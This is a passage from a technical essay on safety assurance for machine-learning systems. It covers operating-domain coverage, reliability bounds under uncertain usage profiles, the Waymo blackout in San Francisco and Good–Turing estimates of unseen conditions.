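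Novelty causes more trouble because the input looks normal. In the example, the list contains only speed and altitude, but the correct response also depends on air temperature, so a monitor that checks the listed factors will accept the warm-air input. Kaakai and colleagues argue that monitoring may be unable to catch such data, since engineers who knew how to detect the difference would have added the missing factor to the list.

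The missing factor therefore produces a conditional shift. If the engineers add temperature to the list and give it to the model as an input, a run of hot days becomes a covariate shift, which they can count. So a longer list can change the type of shift as well as refine a bound. The engineers still need a separate estimate of how much probability lies in conditions missing from the list.

### Which ranges are hard limits

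Most ranges on a list of operating conditions are forecasts. A range is a hard limit only if physics or the system's construction makes it impossible to leave, or if some mechanism reliably stops the system from operating outside it.

The size of the sign in the detector's image has a limit of this kind. For a simple camera facing the sign,

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × width of the sign / distance

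The focal length in pixels measures how much the lens and sensor together magnify a scene. If it is 2,000 pixels and the sign is 1 metre wide (both figures are illustrative), then at 85 metres, the detector's required range, the sign is 2,000 × 1 / 85, or about 24 pixels wide. At 10 metres it is 200 pixels wide. If the detector works only between these distances, every sign it has to find is between about 24 and 200 pixels wide, in any weather and at any airport where the assumptions hold.

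The assumptions can fail in ordinary ways. A replacement camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels would shrink the distant sign to 12 pixels, as would software that halves the image resolution. A non-standard sign 60 centimetres wide would measure 14 pixels. A sign turned 60 degrees away from the camera would lose half its apparent width. An engineer can look up or control each of these factors, so the limit is far easier to defend than a claim about how similar two sets of photographs are.

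A record of the evidence for the detector might look like this, again with illustrative values apart from the taxi speed:

| Factor | Range | Evidence | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the sign in the image | 24 to 200 pixels | Geometry, camera data sheet, sign standard | A different camera, a non-standard sign, an oblique view |
| Brightness value of a pixel | 0 to 255 | Image format | A change of format |
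| Height of the sun above the horizon | At most 63.4 degrees | Astronomy, for airports at latitude 50 degrees or higher | A customer who flies to Madrid |
| Taxi speed | At most 30 knots | Operating assumption | A pilot who taxis faster |
| Rainfall | At most 50 millimetres per hour | Ten years of weather records | A heavier storm |

Thirty knots would become a hard limit on taxi speed if the system switched itself off above it. No such switch exists for rain, so the 50-millimetre figure remains a forecast, however long the weather records are. The pixel range is a hard limit, but it is nearly useless because almost any picture satisfies it.

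Even a good hard limit doesn't show how often each value within it will occur. By the earlier calculation, the aircraft has about 19 metres in which to see the sign and decide, so it must decide from images taken between 85 and 66 metres away. In those images the sign grows only from 24 to 30 pixels wide. A training set with sign widths spread evenly from 24 to 200 pixels would stay within the limit, but only about 4% of its examples would show signs of the size that matters most.

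### The DLR coverage method

After setting a range for every factor, the engineers still have to show that the test data cover the whole domain. EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes, with one dimension for each factor, and counting the data points in each box. It lets the developer choose the size of the boxes. It concedes that such factors may not describe images in enough depth, since nobody can codify every possible background.

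Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turn the suggestion into a method. They work at the German Aerospace Center, DLR, and their procedure has five steps:

1. Group related factors. Type and intensity of precipitation, for example, can become one factor. The engineers then check that the grouping has not hidden a difference that matters for safety.
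2. Analyse the dependencies between factors. Some follow exactly from physics. Others, such as the relation between wind and visibility, have to be estimated from data.
3. Write constraints that remove combinations. An exact dependency can show that a combination is out of reach. Removing one merely because it is improbable requires the regulator's consent.
4. Divide each remaining factor into bins, with finer bins where small differences matter more. One bin from each factor together make up a cell.
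5. Test the coverage. A cell counts as covered if it contains at least one data point, and coverage is complete when this is true of every cell that the constraints have left. The empty cells become a list of scenarios to run next.

The case study is VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Five variables describe an encounter.

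| Variable | Range | Possible bins | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 values | 9 | 1 |

The full table gives 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues reduce these to 192,000 by using the last column's single bin for two variables, the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advice. The intruder flies level in their scenarios, and they leave out the previous advice because it does not describe the positions of the aircraft. This 99.7% cut is a choice about what to test, and both variables can still affect the advice the pilot receives. Real intruders climb and descend, and the system uses the previous advice to keep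 its output steady from one second to the next.

Two constraints then shrink the 192,000 cells. The first follows from how fast the aircraft can close the gap between them. A near collision here means passing within 100 feet vertically. If only the pilot's own aircraft changes altitude, at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, then with τ seconds left a near collision is possible only from an altitude difference of at most

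h(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200 · τ / 60) feet

With 10 seconds left, this is 633 feet, and at about 26 seconds or more it covers the whole range. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for instance because the pilot's own aircraft is below the intruder and descending.

The constraints together cut the number of cells by 60.2%, to 76,416. Stefani and colleagues call this reduction conservative because it removes a combination only if that combination is provably infeasible or non-critical.

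That description suits the first constraint better than the second. Averaged over the 60 seconds, the first keeps about 80% of the cells and the second then removes half of what is left, which accounts for the published total. So most of the reduction comes from the second. The first allows for an aircraft that heads towards the intruder's altitude as fast as it can, whereas the second assumes that an aircraft moving away will keep moving away. But an aircraft 200 feet below the intruder and descending, with 40 seconds to go, has ample time to level off and climb into the intruder's path. It might do so because the network gave the wrong advice, and a test set without such encounters would never reveal that error.

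The first constraint also assumes that the intruder flies level. If the intruder can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute too, the gap can close twice as fast, and the full altitude range matters from 13 seconds upwards instead of 26. Werner and colleagues allow 5,000 feet per minute for each aircraft in their table for a related system. At that rate, the full range matters from about 8 seconds upwards. Engineers therefore have to justify the speeds they use, even though the form of the limit follows from physics.

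An engineer who wants a support bound can exclude a combination of conditions only if the system cannot receive it. This is stricter than requiring that the combination cannot cause an accident. For example, two aircraft 1,400 feet apart with five seconds to go will not collide, but the network still receives that input and has to respond. The constraint rules out a collision but doesn't show how often the input occurs. If the test data omit this combination, its density ratio is infinite.

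Coverage was low. Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations, but these fell into just 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. The constraints left 76,416 cells, and the data covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. The constraints therefore discard more than two thirds of the occupied cells. An occupied cell held about 300 rows on average, so the data set was large mainly because many rows fell into the same cells. Nobody had designed those simulations to cover the domain, and the useful result is the list of 74,415 cells that the constraints allow but the data doesn't cover.

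Filling the cells would still prove little about the system's behaviour, because a cell counts as covered even if the network gave the wrong answer at its only data point. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this, and call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. One correct answer would not be enough either, since a model that fails on half the inputs in a cell passes one random test half the time. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in a cell is below 1%, an engineer needs 299 independent tests without an error. For 76,416 cells that makes almost 23 million tests, which might be feasible in a simulator but not in test flights.

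The road traffic metric in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) can require more than one example. It pairs each type of scenario, such as another car cutting in, with each of a set of tags, such as "truck". For each pair, it counts the examples up to a required number n and divides by n, then averages the results over all pairs. Applied to drone footage of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving on German motorways, with 10 scenario types and 18 tags, it gave 100% coverage for n = 10. But the tags describe only the types, positions, speeds and manoeuvres of vehicles, not weather or light, so the footage could have reached 100% even if it contained no rain. The metric measures coverage only of the listed tags, which de Gelder and colleagues say should come from the ODD.

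### Ranges and cells that mislead

It is circular to fill in a range with the smallest and largest values in the training data, though this is the easiest way to do it. It assumes that inputs in use will stay within the range of the training data, which the bound is supposed to establish. A team with data only from passenger jets could easily have listed Mach 0.4 as the top speed for take-off and had no reason to doubt it.

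In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) make a serious case for using data to define the operating conditions. They argue that experts can often state the range of a single factor but can hardly specify in advance how factors constrain one another, particularly when weather is involved. Their method places a smooth bump around each recorded condition and counts a new condition as inside the domain if the combined height of the bumps there exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on held-back recorded data so that only a chosen share of genuine conditions falls outside. The resulting boundary follows the data more closely than the smallest convex boundary around all the points, which can enclose regions where the system was never meant to work.

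However, the chosen share holds only for conditions from the same source as the recorded ones. If the recordings come from summer, the method describes summer conditions, and the engineer cannot use it to find out whether the customer will also fly in January. Werner and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this method, advise developers to search existing data sets for factors they have missed. But they warn against generating the whole domain from a data set, because it may not represent the conditions of use. It seems right to use the data to find possible factors and relations between them, and to take the limits from the task.

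Some factors have a sensible range, but the deployed system has no instrument to measure them. For example, the sign detector may be unable to tell dirt on its camera lens from mist. Werner and colleagues want such factors in the domain anyway, so that developers record them while collecting data and include them in training. This helps the model but leaves the range unchecked after release. The engineers can add an instrument, or require someone to clean the lens before each flight and keep a log. Otherwise, they should assume the factor can take any physically possible value and test the detector accordingly.

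The size of the cells has to suit the model's inputs, and equal steps in a convenient unit may not achieve this. If the engineers divide the distance to the sign into 10-metre steps, the sign's width halves from 200 to 100 pixels within the nearest step but shrinks only from 27 to 24 pixels within the farthest. The nearest cell therefore contains very different images. The engineers could cover the range more evenly with twelve cells, each spanning a change in width of no more than 20%.

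Dividing every factor finely soon produces too many cells to manage. Ten factors with 5 bins each give 9,765,625 cells, most of which will never contain a test image. Coarse cells are easier to fill but rely more on within-class invariance, because drizzle and a cloudburst in the same "rain" cell are assumed to be interchangeable. Stefani and colleagues suggest temporarily refining a grouped range to see whether new safety-critical behaviour appears. The same check works for any cell with enough test data. The engineer splits the cell in two and compares the error rates. If the rate is 1% for drizzle and 15% for a cloudburst, the two belong in separate cells.

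## Limiting how often each condition occurs

After listing the condition classes, an engineer needs an upper limit on the share of inputs that each hard class will supply in use. Suppose a detector gets 4% of inputs wrong at night in rain, 1% in other bad weather and 0.05% in everything else, and that the first two classes make up at most 5% and 30% of use. The worst mix within these limits fills the hardest class first and then the next hardest:

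5% · 4% + 30% · 1% + 65% · 0.05% ≈ 0.53%

The easy class needs no limit, because more easy inputs only lower the total. The work lies in justifying the 5% and the 30%.

### Logs, pilots, records and experts

Logs from an earlier release or a similar product are usually the best source because they record what people did with it. If none of n independent inputs in a log belongs to a class, then with 95% confidence the class makes up at most about 3/n of use. For a log of 3,000 inputs, that limit is about 0.1%. But a log cannot contain uses that the logged product did not offer. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, warn that new functions may change how people use a service, and that a usage profile that seemed unlikely before release may turn out to be the norm.

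A pilot run tests the real product, but usually for a short time and in few places. Suppose the airport sign detector runs for 100 days at one airport, with 20 taxi operations a day, half of them at night. It rains on 6 of the nights, so 60 of the 2,000 operations (3%) take place at night in rain. If the operations were independent, the 95% upper limit on this share would be about 3.7%.

However, the ten operations each night share the same weather, so for this purpose the pilot contains 100 observations, not 2,000. Six wet nights in 100 give an upper limit of 11.5% of nights, or 5.75% of operations. The difference matters because, in the earlier calculation, the detector missed its safety target once such conditions exceeded roughly 5% of operations. Even 5.75% is optimistic if wet nights come in spells, and 100 summer nights are poor evidence of how often November nights are wet. Companies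 also choose where to run their pilots, which was the problem with California's reports on self-driving test cars.

Weather and traffic records cover many years, but the weather records give the share of hours in which a condition occurs at a weather station, and the engineer needs the share of operations it affects. If it rains in 8% of hours and the busiest hour has three times the average traffic, rain can affect at most 24% of operations. Matching each hour's weather to the flight schedule would usually give a much lower figure.

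Separate records also don't show how often conditions occur together. If 30% of operations take place at night and 8% in rain, the share in both is at most 8%, the smaller of the two shares. Multiplying them gives a limit of 2.4%, but only if rain is no more common at night than by day. Some classes, such as glare off wet concrete, have no records at all because weather stations don't measure them.

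The remaining source of limits is expert judgement. Experts know about plans that aren't in any record, such as an airline's decision to open a winter route. They can also give reasons for a limit, such as the airport closing from 11 pm to 6 am. It helps to ask them for a maximum in units they know, such as wet nights per year. If an expert gives a small number without a reason, the engineer should list it as an assumption.

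Wherever the limits come from, an engineer who sets many of them needs more confidence in each. With 50 limits at 95% confidence each, two or three may be wrong. Setting each at 99.9% is enough for 95% confidence in all 50 together, but it raises the limit for a class that never appears in the log from about 3/n to 6.9/n.

### A customer inside the tested population

One limit needs no condition classes at all. Suppose developers test the detector on a random sample of taxi operations from a whole group of airlines, and their first customer is one of these airlines, with 20% of the operations. Every input the customer supplies already belongs to the tested population. If the customer's share of that population is a, then for each of the customer's inputs

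Q(x) / P(x) ≤ 1 / a

Here the density ratio is at most 5, so the customer's error rate is at most five times the rate in testing.

The argument also covers conditional shift, which the other inequalities do not. If the correct answer for the same image is different at this airline, the group's test data already include those cases in the right proportion, and errors on them count towards the measured rate. The engineer also does not have to assume within-class invariance.

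This limit holds only if the customer's operations are part of what the developers sampled. It doesn't hold for an airline that has since moved to a new airport, or whose pilots taxi differently because they now rely on the detector. The limit also weakens quickly as the customer's share shrinks. A customer with 2% of operations has a density ratio of up to 50. An hour of average traffic is 1/8,760 of a year's traffic, so a low annual error rate barely limits the error rate in any one hour.

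### What passed tests show under a different profile

Engineers usually have to work with limits on separate classes, because most deployments are not slices. The nuclear industry has a useful result for this. A reactor's protection system must shut the reactor down when, for example, pressure or temperature leaves the safe range. Each such event is called a demand, and regulators want a limit on the probability that the system fails on one. At Sizewell B, a British power station, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed limit of 1 failure per 1,000 demands.

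If a system fails each test with probability f, it passes N independent tests with probability (1 − f)^N. If it passes them all, the 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this probability falls to α = 5%, which is approximately ln(1/α) / N, or 3/N. The calculation requires each kind of demand to occur as often in testing as in use. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) remove this requirement in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*.

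Let n(k) be the number of tests in class k, e(k) the unknown probability of failure in that class, and q(k) the share of inputs in use that belong to it. The system passed all the tests.

1. The chance of passing them all is the product of [1 − e(k)]^n(k) over the classes. Failure probabilities remain plausible, at the chosen confidence, as long as this product is at least α.
2. Because 1 − e is never larger than exp(−e), all plausible values satisfy Σ n(k) · e(k) ≤ ln(1/α). A few implausible values satisfy it too, which can only make the final bound more cautious.
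3. The probability of failure in use is Σ q(k) · e(k), which equals Σ [q(k)/n(k)] · n(k) · e(k).
4. Replacing every ratio q(k)/n(k) with the largest one gives

e(Q) ≤ max[q(k)/n(k)] · ln(1/α)

Bishop and Povyakalo give the bound as max(p_i/n_i) · ln(1/α), where p_i is the share of class i in use and n_i is the number of tests in that class. In the worst case, all the undetected failures are in the class with the fewest tests relative to its use. If the test shares match the shares in use, every p_i/n_i equals 1/N, where N is the total number of tests, and the formula reduces to the standard one. Otherwise the bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of a class's share in use to its share of the tests. That ratio is the density ratio between classes, so the bound relies on within-class invariance.

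Their example has 3,000 tests in five classes, and the 95% bound is 0.001 when the profiles match. They then suppose that class 3, which had only 6 tests, has its share of use rise by 10 percentage points, while class 5's share falls by the same amount.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | New share in use | q(k)/n(k) · ln(1/α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 0.0010 |
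| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.0509 |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.0008 |

The bound rises to 0.051, which is 51 times as high as before. Six passed tests are compatible with a failure probability of up to 39% in class 3, so the exact bound is 10.2% of 39%, or 0.040. The approximation in step 2 gives a higher bound because it allows a failure probability of up to 50%. The gap between the two bounds shrinks as the number of tests in the worst class grows.

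The increase comes entirely from how little anyone knew about class 3. The system has not changed, and 99.8% of its tests were in other classes. Bishop and Povyakalo give a more extreme case, in which engineers estimate a demand's share at one in a million, give or take one in 10,000. If the true share is at the top of that range, the bound is about 100 times as high. An expert could easily be wrong by that much about something so rare.

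It is tempting to average over the classes instead of taking the worst one. W. Ehrenberger proposed such a formula in 2013, ln(1/α) · Σ q(k)²/n(k). For the new profile it gives about 0.006, less than a sixth of the exact bound. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.002, which seems to leave out the factor ln(1/α), but their criticism stands either way.)

Pietrantuono and colleagues review several experiments in which errors in the profile had little effect on reliability estimates, and others in which they had a clear effect. This may be partly because a wrong profile doesn't change the estimate if the system fails equally often in every class. The bound cannot depend on equal failure rates, because six tests are far too few to show that class 3 is as reliable as the rest.

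### Buying tolerance with extra tests

An engineer who cannot determine the profile precisely can add tests in the classes where the uncertainty would loosen the bound. In the example, 300 more tests in class 3 bring its total to 306. Its ratio is then 10.2% / 306, or 1/3,000, and the bound for the new profile returns to 0.001. The 300 is the 3,000 original tests multiplied by the 10 percentage points of uncertainty.

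This protects only against growth in class 3. If class 1 gains the 10 points instead, it has 17.8% of use and 234 tests, and the bound is 0.0023. (The paper's table gives 0.0022, apparently a misprint, since the formula and the text's factor of 2.3 both give 0.0023.) With 300 extra tests in every class, 4,500 in all, the original bound holds whichever class grows, as long as none gains more than 10 points.

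The same reasoning gives a simple rule for planning. If u(k) is the upper limit on the share of class k, then N · u(k) tests in each class keep the bound at ln(1/α)/N for every profile within the limits. The total is N times the sum of the limits:

- If the engineer knows the profile exactly, the limits add up to 1 and 3,000 tests are enough.
- If each of the five classes may gain 10 points, they add up to 1.5, which gives the 4,500 tests above.
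- If the engineer knows nothing, each limit is 100%, they add up to 5, and the plan needs 15,000 tests.

Not knowing the profile therefore means running more tests, and the engineer can weigh those extra tests against the effort of learning the profile. If a year of weather data would lower one limit from 20% to 10%, it would save 300 tests. Collecting the data may not be worth the trouble if the tests run in a simulator, but it probably is if each test means taxiing an aircraft past a sign.

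Guarding against small errors in how often rare classes occur takes few extra tests. Bishop and Povyakalo consider 50 very rare classes with at least 5 tests each, which adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 required for a 99% confidence bound of 0.001. But 5 tests out of 4,600 are enough only for a class that makes up no more than about 0.11% of use, and a class that might reach 10% needs 460 tests.

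Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, had earlier tried to make testing insensitive to the profile. He assumed that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault, and proposed testing each branch of a program in proportion to its length. In his simplest example, a program has two branches of equal length. If testers use both equally, his bound on the average failure rate stays the same even if customers send 99% of their inputs down one branch. If testers send 99% down one branch and customers then use both equally, the bound rises by a factor of 17. He concedes that loops and shared subroutines make a perfectly balanced test unlikely in real programs. The method transfers poorly to neural networks because a typical image classifier runs the same code on every image. For these networks, condition classes have to take the place of branches.

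Bishop and Povyakalo's bound also requires that no test fail. This is realistic for a protection system, and perhaps for the complete sign detector, but not for the network inside it, whose requirements allow some misses. For a component with known errors, the engineer has to use measured error rates for each class, or the density ratio. If a test of the whole system fails, the developers must correct the fault and start the tests again, because a retrained network may behave differently in every class.

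### Averaging over possible profiles

Pietrantuono and colleagues object that worst-case bounds require longer and more expensive testing than an accurate estimate would. They treat the profile as a random quantity and use a probability distribution to describe an assessor's beliefs about it. Their examples are web services, where each class is a type of request.

The first stage of the method uses a Dirichlet distribution to describe the shares of the classes. The distribution has one number per class, which works like a count of past observations, so the expected share of a class is its number divided by the total. The second stage uses a Beta distribution to describe the failure probability of each class, with one number for failures and one for successes. New data add to these counts. An assessor with no prior opinion starts with every number set to 1.

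In one of their examples the service handles 4,000 requests in five classes:

| Class | Requests | Failures | Expected share | Expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2 | 7.5% | 3/302 |
| 2 | 800 | 1 | 20% | 2/802 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 1 | 37.5% | 2/1,502 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1 | 25% | 2/1,002 |
| 5 | 400 | 0 | 10% | 1/402 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the products gives an expected failure probability of about 0.0025. With a fixed profile in which class 1 makes up 40% of requests and class 3 only 10%, the figure would be 0.0052. The method also gives the whole distribution of the failure probability, so the assessor can work out the chance that it exceeds some threshold. That chance matters more for safety than the average, which depends only on the expected shares and so stays the same however unsure the assessor is about the profile.

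They tested the method on five real language-processing services. The true profile differed from the test profile by roughly 30%, and the estimate from testing alone was off by 0.024 on average. After 2,500 requests in operation, the error fell to 0.005. This is a good result for the use they recommend, correcting an estimate soon after release, but the correction needs data from the deployed service.

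Before release, the estimated failure probability depends heavily on the starting numbers, and setting them all to 1 makes it depend on how many classes the tests are divided into. With 3,000 passed tests in a single class, the expected failure probability is 1/3,002, or 0.0003. If the same tests are divided into 50 equally common classes of 60 tests each, it becomes 1/62, or 0.016, about 50 times as high. The test results are the same, but the calculation now starts by assuming, separately for each class, that failure and success are equally likely. Bishop and Povyakalo's bound is 0.001 in both cases.

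A prior for the profile is defensible if it consists of real counts from comparable use, such as an earlier release with the same customers, and if the conclusion still holds when the inputs are divided into classes differently. The assessor should also scale the counts down if the observations are not independent. If the 4,000 requests are treated as independent, the estimated share of class 1 is 7.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. But if they arrived over 20 days and the requests within each day were much alike, the effective number of observations would be closer to 20. The standard deviation would then be almost 6 points, and the assessor should scale the Dirichlet numbers down until they add up to 20. Numbers that come from an expert's guess should likewise add up to the number of observations the guess is worth.

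Another problem, which is harder to fix, is that when one class becomes more common in a Dirichlet distribution, every other class tends to become rarer. But in real conditions, several hard classes often become more common together. A storm, for example, brings rain, darkness, flooded streets and broken traffic lights.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in the city, had prepared for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, and sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the procedure had worked in smaller outages.

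In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that the first traffic signals failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for some hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at intersections for them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car resumed driving by itself, and not all of the stops were related to dark signals.

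City officials gave a harsher account at a hearing in March 2026. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city's emergency director testified that trouble with the cars began almost immediately and that one of her staff spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

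A yearly average would not have revealed this risk. Suppose Waymo's cars cross 200,000 signals a day in the region (an illustrative figure). Then 7,000 dark signals make up 3.5% of that day's total but only 0.01% of the year's. If an engineer had promised that at most 1 signal in 1,000 would be dark over the year, the actual rate would have been about a tenth of that limit, and the cars would still have blocked the streets.

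The delays came from the number of requests per minute. Waymo said at the hearing that it has about 70 remote staff working at any one time for the entire fleet, CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports. It has not published how long a request takes, but suppose each takes two minutes, so that 70 people can answer 35 a minute. If a normal evening brings 20 requests a minute, nobody waits long. If the blackout adds another 20, the queue grows by 5 cars a minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait about 8 minutes. If the blackout adds only 10, there is hardly any queue.

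So the same car at the same dark signal may do well or badly depending on how many other cars are requesting help. This violates an assumption behind every formula above, that a class's error rate does not depend on how common the class is. The failure rate at dark signals was low in earlier outages, but dark signals were rare then.

Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, describes ways such a failure can make itself worse. Robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, and he suggests that a poor system for sorting requests can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would explain. He also suggests that the cars may have lost their wireless connection. CBS News gives this as the cause, while Waymo, in its filing, does not mention it and attributes the delays to the volume of requests. In either case, the outage created the need for help and may also have reduced the help available. It also reached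 Waymo's own facilities, so the company began recalling some cars to the depot at about 3 p.m.

### Common causes and the worst hour

A common cause is a single event that puts many inputs into a hard class at the same time. Ignoring common causes can make a dangerous peak look impossible. Suppose each of 800 cars spends 1% of its time waiting for a remote answer, so that 8 are waiting on average. If the cars ran into difficulty independently, the chance of finding more than 30 waiting at a given moment would be below one in a billion. If a blackout leaves more than 30 waiting at once, that chance is at least the chance that a blackout is under way, which is far higher. "This is not an edge case," Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), adding that California loses power all the time.

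The engineer therefore needs a second profile, for the worst period. They build it by listing events that could affect many inputs together and estimating the share of each class during each event. The period should be about as long as it takes for the system to develop problems. For the remote staff, that was less than an hour, so even a limit on the daily share would have been too coarse.

The profile also has to contain absolute numbers, because the percentages can stay the same while the fleet grows. A share of 1% means ten times as many simultaneous requests when the fleet is ten times as large. Waymo says it set up its confirmation procedure early in its deployment and is now adapting it to its current scale.

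Peak numbers can be easier to limit than averages, because some of the factors have a natural maximum. In the illustration, the 20 extra requests a minute could come from 400 cars that each reach a signal every two minutes, with half the signals dark and one dark signal in five prompting a request. Nobody knows in advance how many signals a blackout will darken, but neither the share of dark signals nor the share of cars that ask for help can exceed 100%, and the company controls the number of cars. The ceiling is therefore 200 requests a minute, against a spare capacity of 15. Without forecasting any blackouts, the engineer can see that the procedure depends on most signals working or most cars not asking for help.

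Some peaks come from scheduled events. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic trapped dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). An engineer can get the date and place of such an event from a public programme, and can use traffic counts from the year before.

Bad weather can often be forecast a few days ahead, so an operator can suspend service before it arrives. On 18 November 2026 Waymo stopped its San Francisco service after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The following Monday it paused the service before the next storms arrived (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). Pausing in advance keeps flooded streets to a near-zero share of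 the streets the cars drive on, provided that the forecast is right and the company acts on it.

Substation fires and earthquakes come without such warning. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand some proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake. For these events, the peak profile has to be based on the whole fleet being on the road when they begin.

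Testers then use the peak profile to plan the tests. If dark signals could make up 30% of all signals during a blackout, the rule above gives 900 tests of dark signals for every 3,000 in the basic plan, even if the annual share would justify only one. Running these tests one at a time would check how a car behaves at a dark signal, but to find the queue that builds up for remote staff, the testers would have to send the requests all at once.

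## Estimating what the list of conditions leaves out

In the bound e(Q) ≤ M · e(P) + r, the term r covers inputs that belong to no listed class. Its value has so far been assumed, but a pilot run can provide evidence for it. Engineers may be able to estimate from the pilot how common forgotten classes are, even if a particular one, such as sandstorms, never occurred during it. A list can also omit a factor that varies within familiar classes, such as the make of the camera. Counting classes will not reveal this kind of omission, so detecting it requires other methods.

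### Classes that appear once

Suppose a pilot run of the airport sign detector records 10,000 taxi operations, across enough airports and days that we can treat them as independent. Reviewers assign each operation to a condition class, adding a new class when none fits. At the end, 40 classes contain exactly one operation. The engineer wants to know the missing mass, the total probability of all the classes that the pilot never recorded.

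We can estimate the share of future operations that will belong to a new class by removing each of the pilot's 10,000 operations in turn and checking whether its class occurs among the other 9,999. The class is missing when the operation was the only one of its kind. This is true of 40 operations, so about 0.4% of future operations should belong to a new class. This is the Good–Turing estimate, the number of classes seen once divided by the sample size.

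Alan Turing developed the Good-Turing estimator during the Second World War while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* reports that the navy's operators picked three-letter sequences from a book and tended to reuse entries, such as those on a page where the binding had a crease. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the next sequence had already appeared.

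A short calculation gives the same result. Let p(k) be the probability of class k in the population that the pilot samples, and let n be the number of independent inputs.

1. Class k stays unseen with probability [1 − p(k)]^n, so the missing mass is on average Σ p(k) · [1 − p(k)]^n.
2. Class k appears exactly once with probability n · p(k) · [1 − p(k)]^(n−1).
3. Adding this up over all classes and dividing by n gives the average of the Good–Turing estimate, Σ p(k) · [1 − p(k)]^(n−1).
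4. The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p(k) in each term. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n.

For the pilot, 1/n is 0.01 percentage points, so the bias hardly matters. How the reviewers classify unfamiliar operations matters more. If they put all of these operations in a class called "other", that class soon contains many operations and no longer counts as a class seen once. The reviewers have to decide what is new about each unfamiliar operation.

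### From an estimate to an upper limit

A safety case needs a limit that the missing mass is unlikely to exceed. McAllester and Schapire proved the first such limit, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the distribution:

missing mass ≤ estimate + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ) / n)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the limit for the pilot is 0.4% + 9.2% = 9.6%. The constants follow from the proof. Very rare unseen classes contribute √2, more common unseen classes contribute √3, and chance variation in the number of classes seen once adds another √2. The logarithm contains a 3 because the proof uses three inequalities, each of which may fail. The paper's more general two-sided theorem is much weaker and would give an upper limit of about 79%.

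Even 9.6% is far too cautious here. If the missing mass were that large, the pilot should have produced nearly a thousand classes with a single operation, but it produced only 40. The formula adds 9.2 percentage points regardless of how many such classes there are.

*Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012), a paper about finding dangerous faults in power grids, gives a tighter version based on a later inequality by McAllester and Ortiz. It replaces the constant 4.56 with 2.41 and the 3 in the logarithm with a 4. This lowers the limit for the pilot to 5.5%, but the added term still does not depend on how many classes appeared exactly once.

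Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, uses the order in which the inputs arrived. The probability that the next input opens a new class equals the missing mass at that moment, and the missing mass can only fall as more classes appear. The share T of the last m inputs that opened a new class therefore tends to overestimate the missing mass at the end. One of his inequalities is approximately

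missing mass ≤ 2 · T + 2.87 · ln(1/δ) / m

Suppose 25 of the last 5,000 operations opened a new class. Then T is 0.5%, and the limit is 1.0% + 0.17%, or about 1.2%. The engineer has to choose m before looking at the data.

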